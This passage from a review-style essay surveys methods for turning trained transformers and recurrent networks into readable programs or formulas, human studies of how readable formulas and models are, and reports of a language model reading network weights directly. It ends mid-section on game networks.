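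One small transformer learned to recall which number had followed a letter. Given a, 1, b, 2, a, it should answer 1. The first attention head labels every position with the token before it, so the 1 gets the label "a". The second head starts from the final a, finds the position with the label "a", and copies the 1. Each head appears in the Python code as a short list of rules.

The code computes exactly the same function as the final network, so this is a case of reading a transformer's weights directly. But replacing soft choices with fixed ones can greatly reduce accuracy. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested such networks on nine tasks in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. In one run on addition, an intermediate network with soft choices got 90.50 per cent of complete answers right, while the program extracted from the same weights got 14.16 per cent.

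Earlier studies had scored each output token separately, which hides many failures. The table compares this score with the share of completely correct answers for the best ordinary run on five of the tasks:

| Task | Correct tokens (%) | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Matching two kinds of brackets | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| Addition with hints | 91.5 | 39.7 |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9 | 16.5 |
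| Addition | 75.1 | 2.7 |

Changes to the training procedure, including some from a 2025 successor called Adaptive Transformer Programs, gave mixed results. Better-chosen training examples helped much more and raised the score on addition to 76.30 per cent.

The code was clearly useful in one case. A program that counts how often each value occurs had passed every sampled test, but an automatic checker found that it answered 6 for seven copies of the number 4. Reading the code, Lee and colleagues saw that the program counted to seven correctly. It couldn't answer 7 because no training example had needed that answer, so the list of possible outputs stopped at 6. They added examples with larger counts and retrained the network with five random seeds. All five networks were right on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs. (The missing 7 wasn't the only problem, since another network of the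 same size had also made mistakes with values that occurred six times.)

The program that ranks values by frequency worked less well. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. The code correctly counted four 4s. The mistake came from the final step, which still uses ordinary weights to add up scores. Without the count, the scores for second place were 15.89 for 3 and 15.80 for 4. The count then subtracted 8.58 from the score for 3 and 1.45 from the score for 4, so the program chose 4 again. This explains how the mistake happened, but not why the weights have those values or how to fix them. After retraining with different examples and a larger network, the program was still wrong, answering 4, 1, 1.

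### Fitting formulas to what the parts do

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended Transformer Programs to continuous numbers with a model called the Discrete Transformer. Each of its small feed-forward networks usually takes two numbers and returns one. The weights specify which numbers each part takes as input, but a program infers what the part does from its behavior when run. The program checks whether an attention head always attends a fixed distance back, or picks the largest or smallest recent value. It then uses PySR, the genetic program that did best on ERBench, to fit a formula to each small network.

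For example, one task asks whether the last two bits, x and y, are different. The extracted code computes

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

and returns −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y. Multiplied out, this is 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01, which is very close to x + y − 2xy. That expression gives 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Across 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were always right on 20. On the hardest, a simulation of magnetic motion, they were right only 2 per cent of the time.

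*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) is a software package that applies the same kind of fitting to any part of an existing network. It records the part's inputs and outputs, runs PySR on them without using the weights, and replaces the part with the resulting formula. This works well when the part has a clearly defined task. In networks that simulate moving particles, for example, it recovered the true laws for the forces between particles.

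A language model is much harder. Tan and colleagues replaced feed-forward layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. Each layer receives 1,536 numbers, too many for PySR, so they compressed the input to 32 numbers and the output to 8, and fitted eight formulas. They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It was 10.79 for the original model. The table shows how much it rose, starting with the least important layers:

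| Layers changed | Replaced by formulas | Compressed, with the original layer kept | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the compression causes most of the loss, and the figures for one layer support this. But removing that layer raised perplexity by 0.57, and using the formulas in its place still raised it by 0.44, so the formulas preserved only about a fifth of the layer's benefit. In the second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while compression and the formulas together raised it by 1,982. The formulas' inputs are also unnamed mixtures of the original numbers, so even an accurate formula would be hard to interpret.

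Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the arithmetic of a small Llama model. For the product of two three-digit numbers, PySR chose

x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀))

They take the extra term as a sign of systematic error. The model may well make such errors, but the formula is no evidence that it computes a sine. Sine was one of only three functions that PySR could apply to a single value, and the plain product was also among its candidates. Nobody compared the formula with the model's internal calculations.

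### Programs inside ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers with a standard design and standard dense training into RASP programs. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their method multiplies out the weight matrices, so each operation refers to tokens and positions instead of unlabelled dimensions. The resulting program matches the transformer exactly if the normalisation steps can be treated as linear.

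This program is usually far too long to read. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes lines that make little difference and replaces tables of numbers with simple operations where it can. This left three lines, which compute the share of each character in the string and choose the largest. A one-layer model for the same task started at 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program.

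Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if its predictions match the transformer's on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Their method succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on, and for 9 of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It failed for every model that couldn't handle longer inputs, and those models may not contain a short program.

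A dense transformer can reduce to a few lines if its task has a simple rule and it has learned that rule, so neither the transformer design nor dense training is enough to make weights unreadable. Judging by the two story models, dense training seems to harm readability much more on ordinary text, where a model has to store a huge number of separate facts and patterns. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of it might.

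How directly these methods read the weights varies a great deal:

| Method | Taken from the weights | Found by running the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits in weight-sparse transformers | The connections and their strengths | Which nodes belong to the circuit and what they respond to |
| Descriptions of single weights | Nothing | When removing the weight changes the predictions |
| Transformer Programs | The whole program | Nothing |
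| Discrete Transformer | Which values each part reads, and how the output combines them | What each part does with them |
| Decompiled transformers | The full-length program | Which lines to keep and which tables to simplify |
| *SymTorch* | Nothing | The whole formula |

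## Experiments that turn recurrent networks into programs

A recurrent network resembles a loop in a computer program. The hidden state corresponds to the loop's variables, and the weights determine how each new input changes them. Because the network reuses its weights at every step, any one weight is hard to interpret, but a single rule describes the whole computation. If the hidden state takes only a few distinct values, a reader can write that rule as a table without interpreting individual weights.

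Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this approach. Their method, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network on examples of a task and converts it into a short Python program.

### From hidden states to code

MIPS has four steps:

1. **Training.** A program searches for the smallest network that gets every test answer right, trying five random seeds for each size.
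2. **Simplifying.** Mixing the hidden numbers together often leaves the outputs unchanged, provided the weights change to match. MIPS uses this freedom to make the hidden numbers depend on each other as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Naming the states.** MIPS runs the network on the training data, collects the hidden states, and translates them into whole numbers or bits.
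4. **Finding formulas.** It tabulates how each state and input lead to the next state and output, then searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

In the third step, suppose a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS rewrites the values as 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. If the states form four clusters instead, they can stand for two bits. MIPS then tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. (Four bits would need 16 clusters, which have about 21 trillion labellings.)

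Binary addition shows the whole process. At each step, the network receives one bit from each number, starting with the lowest. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as the latest output bit and a carry bit. With b for the old carry and c and d for the new bits, the program it produced computes

output = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Four states and four possible input pairs make 16 cases, but the formulas ignore the previous output and depend only on how many of the three bits are 1:

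| Number of 1s among b, c and d | Output | New carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The program does the column addition that children learn at school, but in base two. To add 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, it starts with the rightmost digits. Both are 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, which with the carry make two 1s again, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The last digits are both 0, so it outputs the carried 1. The result is 100, or 4.

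Michaud and colleagues checked the program with Dafny, a language in which a computer can prove that code meets a specification. They say that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, but the published proof covers only ten-bit numbers, about a million pairs. The proof also applies only to the program, so the network could still fail on an untested input.

Anselmi (2026) studied the same task in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* and proved that certain networks add numbers of any length without error. The smallest has two tanh units and 16 weights and biases. A penalty during training pushes its hidden states into separate regions. Every step maps these regions into their own interiors, so small errors don't build up. The proof still holds if the weights change slightly. Such a proof is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a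 test on samples, but Anselmi knew beforehand which program to look for.

### Correct programs that are hard to recognise

Some of the programs MIPS produced are much clumsier than the adder. The one for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each new number from it, and returns 884 minus the variable. The program is correct, but the 884 and the subtraction come from how the network happened to store the total.

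Simplifying the network first can remove such oddities. Michaud and colleagues give the example of summing the last five numbers, where the program from the simplified network stores the five numbers and adds them. Without the simplification, the program has lines such as −b + e − x + 472 and returns 483 − d. Both programs give the same answers, but few readers would recognise the second as a sum of five numbers.

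The program for the logical AND of two bits is even stranger. It keeps two variables, one of which depends on a six-part condition that includes their previous values. Working through the cases shows that the previous values never affect the output, which is always "c and d". Like OccamNet's formula for the cosine, the program is correct but takes some work to understand.

### Why about half the tasks failed

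MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when it had to write a program from examples, and missed 13 of the tasks MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their recurrent networks couldn't learn, so MIPS's 30 failures were all on tasks the networks had learned.

The paper describes two main reasons why some networks could not be turned into programs. In some networks, the hidden states nearly formed a regular grid, but noise put a few wrong whole numbers into the table. A person could often still guess the rule from such a table, but the formula search needed every entry to be right. In other networks, the hidden state was continuous, so there was no short list of states. This happened in the tasks that required finding the number that had occurred most often.

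MIPS failed on some small networks, including those for addition in bases 3 to 7, which had only two hidden numbers, like the binary adder. It also failed on the task of tracking the largest number seen so far, which needed only one. That failure may have come from the formula search, whose operations for whole numbers included absolute value and remainder but not maximum. MIPS did solve the tasks that needed an absolute difference or a remainder after division by 3.

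MIPS mostly reads the hidden states and the rule for moving between them. It changes the weights to make the states tidier, and for linear updates it can compute the grid of states from the weight matrices, but it doesn't give each weight a meaning.

Earlier methods also read states and transitions, but they produced only a finite automaton, which is a list of states with a table for moving between them. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) obtained small automata that agreed with their networks more than 99 per cent of the time. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) found that continuing to train a network after it had mastered its task compressed its states and made extraction easier.

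### Swapping the count inside a network

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, object that MIPS produces programs that reproduce a network's behaviour but does not relate them to the network's internal mechanism. This is a little harsh, because MIPS builds its variables from the hidden states. However, Michaud and colleagues counted a program as a success if it solved the task, and did not check whether changing a hidden state would change the network's output as the program predicts.

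Grant and colleagues ran that kind of test on networks that had to count. Each sequence contained 1 to 20 items followed by a signal, and the network then had to produce the same number of responses and stop. One simple program keeps a single count, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and stops when it reaches zero. Another counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

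To look for a count, the researchers trained a rotation of the hidden state, a change of coordinates that puts the count in some coordinates and everything else in the others. They then copied the count coordinates from one run into another. Suppose a network has seen one item and given one response, so it should stop. If it receives the count from a run that has just seen three items, the first program predicts that the network will give three more responses. A trial succeeds only if every remaining token matches the prediction.

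The table gives the success rates in per cent for LSTMs and for GRUs, another common type of recurrent network. The program with two counts has two figures, one for each count:

| Network | Items and responses | One count, up then down | Two separate counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | Different tokens | 94.6 | 48 and 42 |
| LSTM | Different tokens | 99.3 | 54 and 54 |
| GRU | Same token | 37.0 | 25 and 40 |
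| LSTM | Same token | 95.8 | 86 and 80 |

With different tokens, both types of network behaved very much as if they kept a single count. The GRUs in the third row also did the task almost perfectly, but neither program described them well. When Grant and colleagues allowed a more flexible change of coordinates than a rotation, the single count matched those GRUs 99 per cent of the time, but the two separate counts matched them 97 and 98 per cent of the time. These scores were too close to tell which program the networks followed.

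Even the good matches were inexact. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, whereas a counter in ordinary code handles 19 as reliably as 2. Grant and colleagues therefore call the counts "graded". They point out that small numbers were more common in training for both the networks and the rotation, which may explain part of the effect.

The study also shows that picking out single neurons can be misleading. In an LSTM with 20 hidden neurons, two followed the count closely. But copying both their values into another run had the predicted effect only 39.9 per cent of the time, because the network spread the count over many neurons.

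Two-layer transformers solved the task differently, by recalculating the total from all the earlier tokens at every step, roughly adding 1 for each item and subtracting 1 for each response. Grant and colleagues replaced the whole intermediate state at one position with a state from another sequence, and in about 96 per cent of trials the transformer's behaviour did not change, because it had no running count to disturb. They prove that passing a running count from token to token would take another attention layer for every step. A short program can describe either design, but only the recurrent network has a count that one can read from its current state.

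This method is more convincing than MIPS about what happens inside a network, but someone has to propose the program first.

### Reading the weights themselves

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to explain small recurrent networks directly from their weights. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection released in 2026, includes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC accepts an explanation only if it lets someone calculate the network's accuracy from its structure instead of measuring it on samples.

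The researchers did this for a network with 10 weights by checking each region where the network is linear, much as one can check the four-unit network for 2x + 3. They more or less did it for a network with 32 weights. They only partly understand the next network they studied in depth, which has 432 weights.

What they did find in it is a good example of reading recurrent weights. Two of its 16 neurons approximately follow these rules:

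p_new = ReLU(p + q)

q_new = ReLU(x − p − q)

If p + q is the largest number so far, p is set to that sum and q to the amount by which x exceeds it, or to zero if x is not larger. The new p + q is then the new largest number. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair (p, q) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2), which adds up to 5. So ARC's researchers found a running maximum by reading the weights, while MIPS had failed to extract one from a network trained only to compute it.

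Three more neurons each store how far a similar maximum exceeds the latest input, and two of these maxima leave out one earlier input. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not explain them. Using this partial understanding, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. They also improved the 32-weight design by hand, from 98.5 to 99.99 per cent.

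### Larger recurrent networks

In larger networks, researchers have explained parts of the computation without extracting a full program. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers labelled 59 channels as path channels, which store planned moves. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel represents a planned move right from that square, by either a box or the player.

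Erasing the stored contents of these channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Changing the box channels produced the intended move 86 per cent of the time, but changing the player's own channels did so only 53 per cent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the many moments when the player is pushing a box, during which the player's channels have no effect.

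Once the researchers had labelled the channels, they could interpret many of the weights between them. Some weights extend a path by one square in the same direction, and weaker ones let the path turn. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 channels.

Researchers have done similar work on recurrent language models. Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network whose state update is linear for any given input. According to *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), the hidden state of small Mamba models trained to recall pairs of tokens "lacks clear interpretability" in its raw form. Multiplying that state out into the vocabulary shows which pairs the model has stored, much as virtual weights show connections in a transformer. *Interpreting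 and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) uses parts of Mamba's internal activity to steer the model, which doesn't require turning it into a program.

### Fitting the rule directly

OccamNet can skip the extraction step for short recurrences. In the training Costa and colleagues describe, a program applies each sampled rule repeatedly to the rule's own output, up to a chosen number of times, and scores the result after each repetition, so training has to find both the rule and the number of repetitions. It found both in every run on the two short recurrences they tried, and the rule could be read directly from the chosen connections.

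In one important respect, these problems were easier than binary addition, because the rule received no new input after the start and its only memory was its own last output. The network in MIPS had to learn on its own to keep a carry. OccamNet could probably learn the adder's formulas if every training example listed the old and new carry, but the person preparing those examples would already have done the hardest part, which is identifying the carry.

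The user also has to give OccamNet suitable primitives, such as the if-statement in both recurrences. MIPS needs a list of operations too, but only for its last step. If the list lacks a suitable operation, the recurrent network in MIPS can still learn the task, and a person may be able to work out the rule from the table of states.

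## Studies of people reading models and formulas

Researchers can test directly whether a person can work out what a formula or program does. Most such tests have used formulas or simple linear models, and very few have used a trained network. They are still relevant to the claim about symbolic function networks, because these networks give the reader a formula.

### What makes a formula hard to follow

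The most direct evidence on formulas is the survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. It reached 334 people through emails to university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight questions about randomly generated formulas and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

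One question was to find the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is cos(3.14), which is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. Another was to describe how 5√sin(x − 3.14) behaves as x goes from −1 to 1. The sine is negative when x is above zero, and a negative number has no real square root, so the function is bounded but not always defined.

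The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence to get a score between 0 and 100. They then fitted a formula that predicts this score:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 · parts − 0.5 · operations − 3.4 · functions − 4.5 · nesting

"Parts" counts every variable, constant and operation. "Functions" counts only the operations that go beyond arithmetic, such as sine, and "nesting" counts how often one of these is directly inside another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while putting a second sine around an existing one lowers it by 8.6.

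The fit is rough, explaining about half of the variation in scores with an average error of 26 per cent, and it is based on only 73 combinations of the four counts. It also does not account for the numbers in the question, even though anyone who recognises 3.14 as π will find the first example much easier than the same formula with x₂ = 5.

### Short formulas and long sums

Programs for symbolic regression often measure complexity simply by counting parts. de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, in *SRBench++*, point out that this can mislead. The pattern f(g(h(x))) has four parts and f(x) + h(x) · g(x) has eight, yet the longer one can be easier to reason about. The first two rows of this table fill in those patterns, and the last column applies the survey's formula:

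| Formula | Parts | Predicted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sin(cos(√x)) | 4 | 58 |
| sin(x) + √x · cos(x) | 8 | 65 |
| 2x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ + 4x₄ + 5 | 15 | 73 |
| e^(−x) · cos(6x) | 8 | 68 |
| 0.30 cos(6x) + 0.23 cos(7x) + 0.13 cos(5x) + 0.08 cos(8x) + 0.06 cos(4x) | 34 | 46 |
| tan(−0.607 − tan(x)) | 5 | 70 |

The third formula is almost four times as long as the first, but most people could compute it in their heads. If every input is 1, the output is 13, and raising x₂ by 1 always adds 3. The first formula needs a calculator for nearly every x, and a mistake in the square root carries into both later steps. To sketch it, a reader has to realise that the cosine oscillates more slowly as x grows, and that the outer sine keeps the output between about −0.84 and 0.84.

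A long sum can also be harder to read than a short formula. The fourth and fifth formulas, from *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression*, both fit data from a damped pendulum. The short one shows a swing that dies away, but few readers would see that in the five cosines, so counting parts picks out the easier formula here.

The last formula shows a weakness in the survey's score. In *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), a symbolic regression program found it in data on Titanic passengers, with x as the passenger's age. If age is in years, the formula gives about −13 at age 29, −0.5 at 30 and −0.2 at 31, and it would be very hard to sketch. It still scores slightly better than the damped swing, because it has only two functions and a subtraction separates them. The survey included sines and cosines but no tangents, so it never tested readers on a function that goes to infinity repeatedly, as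 this one does about every three years of age.

The paper also uses a language model to interpret the formula. The model picked out tan(x), which the paper then describes as "the rescue-priority steep-change effect of age". But the tangent of an age in years repeats roughly every three years, and no rescue policy would follow that pattern. An explanation of a formula can therefore sound sensible even when the formula doesn't support it.

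### Which formulas people prefer

A single interpretability score suits everyone only if readers find the same things hard. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 61 engineering students. While a genetic program searched for formulas that predicted house prices or credit approval, each student repeatedly saw two candidates and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A small neural network learned the student's preferences and steered the search towards formulas that fit them.

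The researchers then had each of these networks rank about 9,000 formulas. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is what random ordering would give, two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, though some pairs differed much more. The students' rankings differed by about 0.20 from the survey score's ranking and by about 0.25 from a ranking by length. However, the researchers had first trained every student's network on the survey's score for 100 random formulas, which probably made the rankings more alike than the students' opinions were.

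At the end, the students compared formulas from their own session with equally accurate ones chosen by the survey's score or by length. The students had little preference among simple formulas. Among more complex ones, they preferred their own by about 10 to 20 per cent, except on the credit data, where they preferred those chosen by length by about 7 per cent. The credit formulas mostly added and subtracted variables, so length may well have been a good enough measure there.

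These clicks record which formulas looked simpler to the students, but nobody tested whether the students could use the formulas they chose. The variables had no names, and each formula's size appeared beside it, which may have encouraged students to pick the shorter one. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, Icke and Rosenberg (2012) had people copy out expressions as well as rate them. Copying can be marked right or wrong, but a person can copy sin(cos(√x)) correctly without knowing what its graph looks like.

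### Seeing the inside of a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people do with a model's visible coefficients in four far larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model had either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. The "black box" in this study was a linear model with its coefficients hidden, not a neural network.

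In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions best, as expected, since the model just added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

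The model gave too much weight to bathrooms. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the predicted price. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same in the second experiment, which used prices scaled down to typical American levels.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model among those who saw no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who saw one.

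Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. They also considered whether people who could predict the model well might have stuck too closely to their own guess of its output. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, which did not ask for such a guess.

Too much visible detail may make a model harder to predict. In each of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing the model's output than people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this comparison. A linear model with eight coefficients is shorter than many of the formulas that symbolic networks produce.

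The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a dollar or two, and a scientist with a week to study one formula might do much better. The researchers, for example, noticed from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design the three-bathroom apartment. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the same coefficient did not help the participants, who were trying to price an apartment rather than find a flaw in the model.

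The effect of the number of features also depends on the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to use explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. Linear explanations, the simplest type, worked best, but the study found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation mattered.

### Experts judging formulas

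The SRBench benchmark uses automatic tests to measure accuracy and recovery, but its 2022 competition also included an expert's ratings. Each program produced formulas to predict Covid-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease researcher who helped organise the competition, rated her trust in each formula from 1 to 5.

This is weaker evidence on readability than it sounds. Only one expert rated the formulas, and according to de Franca and colleagues, her screen showed each formula with the name of the program, its accuracy, its simplicity score and plots of its predictions. She may have trusted a formula because its curve followed the data. The published score also combines her rating with accuracy and simplicity, so readers can't tell from it how she ranked the formulas. The winner, a program called uDSR, produced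 a nearly linear formula with one interaction between variables.

De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that an expert first has to decide what an interpretable model is, and that comparing every pair of formulas would take far too long.

The results don't show how an expert would judge a symbolic function network. According to Cava Lab's *SRBench Competition 2022*, the only Equation Learner came eighth of nine on the synthetic problems and does not appear in the ranking that includes the expert's ratings. The page gives no reason for its absence.

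A second competition, in 2023, tested how well people could interpret a formula. In Cava Lab's *Symbolic Regression GECCO Competition*, four teams received a real dataset with a description of every variable, and each submitted a formula with a written interpretation. A jury scored the entries partly on how readable the formula was and partly on the quality of the analysis. Under the rules, a large model with a very good interpretation could beat a small one with a poorer interpretation. This task seems closer to how scientists use formulas, but the scores (from 1.75 to 3.25) measure the teams' skill at least as much as the formulas' readability.

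### Studies from 2025 and 2026

When recent papers on symbolic regression and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks include human participants, they seldom ask them to understand a model. *Color Matching Using Hypernetwork-Based Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) had 431 participants judge which of two images better matched a third, without showing them the network's curves. In *LLM-SRBench* (2025), people judged whether pairs of equations were equivalent, and the language model GPT-4o agreed with them on 123 of 130. That supports using GPT-4o to mark such answers, but two equations can be equivalent even if both are hard to follow.

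*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people can read a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Its model adds up one curve for each feature, and the curve that applies can depend on other features. The 25 participants read values off plots of the curves and worked out how a prediction would change if an input changed. On five warm-up questions about a synthetic model, they were right 83.2 per cent of the time.

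So people can read curves of this kind after brief instructions. A single-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold network with one output would look much the same to them. But the study did not test whether people can follow a second layer, where the height read off one curve becomes part of the input to the next and the reader has to keep track of several sums at once.

In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) tried to help readers by having a language model describe formulas in words. A second copy of the model turned each description back into a formula, and a program compared the two formulas at 200 points. If they differed too much, the first copy wrote a more detailed description. The process produced a matching description in 84 per cent of 250 runs. Most of the successful descriptions were at the second of five levels of detail, where the description names each term and the direction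 of its effect.

The test checks whether a description is faithful to the formula, not whether people can use it. A description that gives only directions can't convey a coefficient, so many of the successful descriptions probably quoted the numbers, and reading those would take about as much work as reading the formula. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave a study with human readers to future work.

### A comparison with the same readers

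None of these studies gives the same readers both a symbolic function network and a transformer or recurrent network trained on the same task, and possibly no published study does. Such a study would be feasible with small networks. A researcher could train an OccamNet, a transformer and a recurrent network on the same function of two or three named inputs, and use only test inputs on which the three networks' rounded outputs agree. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the ordinary apartments in their study this way.

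The hard part is deciding what to show the readers. Comparing OccamNet's formula with a transformer's raw weights would be unfair, because someone has already decoded the first and not the second. Separate groups of readers would need to see different things:

| What readers see | What it helps to test |
| --- | --- |
| OccamNet's weights, with decoding instructions | Whether people can read the weights themselves |
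| The formula decoded from OccamNet | How much the decoding helps |
| The transformer's or recurrent network's weights, with instructions for analysing them | Whether those weights are harder to read |
| A formula that a separate program fitted to the transformer's or recurrent network's outputs | Whether the benefit comes from the network or from having any formula |
| Inputs and outputs only | Whether seeing inside helps at all |

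The fourth group matters most because, if its members do as well as those with OccamNet's formula, a user could train any network and fit a formula to it afterwards. OccamNet's formula should have an advantage on inputs where the fitted one no longer matches its network, so the test needs some inputs from outside the training range.

Besides rating how clear a model looks, readers should predict outputs, find an error the researcher planted in the training data, and propose a change to the network that corrects it. The researcher can then make the change and run the network to see whether it works. Readers should also examine some unusual inputs before they see the model, because the order made a big difference in the apartment experiments.

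Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another find the planted error. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the researcher would need about 93 readers in each group, or 465 for all five groups. It is much harder to recruit people to read a transformer's weights than to price apartments.

They would also need a lot of time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people took an average of 25 minutes to work out from example images what two features of a vision model responded to, and then predict the features' responses. OpenAI's researchers needed about a day for each circuit they traced by hand, even in a sparse transformer. A one-hour session might therefore show only that nobody can read a transformer in an hour. Giving readers up to several days and recording how long each takes to reach a correct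 answer would be more informative. Repeating the experiment with larger networks of each kind would show whether OccamNet keeps any advantage once its formula becomes long.

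## Tests of language models as readers of weights

A language model can work through thousands of numbers that no person would have the patience to read, so it may be able to interpret weights that people cannot. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can tell what a small network does from its raw weights, repair it, or write a working network from scratch. They call this weight-space programming.

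Astra had much more help in some of these experiments than in others. The next day, Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, listed what each one allowed:

| Task | Weights in the network | Help | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | None | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 |
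| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | A recording of one failure | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Name the language a small transformer learned | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Pick the more flattering of two language models | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| The same | 270 million | Python and the models' attention patterns | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python and up to 50 runs | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

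Honnibal objects that the post presents two techniques as one. Astra read the numbers directly in its prompt for the first three rows, but for the others it wrote programs to analyse the weights, as a human engineer would. Only the first technique resembles reading a network "simply by looking at the weights", as Dugan and colleagues put it.

Some of the results also rest on very few cases. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that three correct choices between two models would happen by chance one time in eight. Maier also credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs, so that others could check the work within days.

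### What the game networks gave away

Each game network sees a 10 × 10 grid through five channels, which the prompt labelled as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The first layer has 32 units, so it has 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 weights. This means 93 per cent of the network's 17,253 weights connect to a known square and channel.

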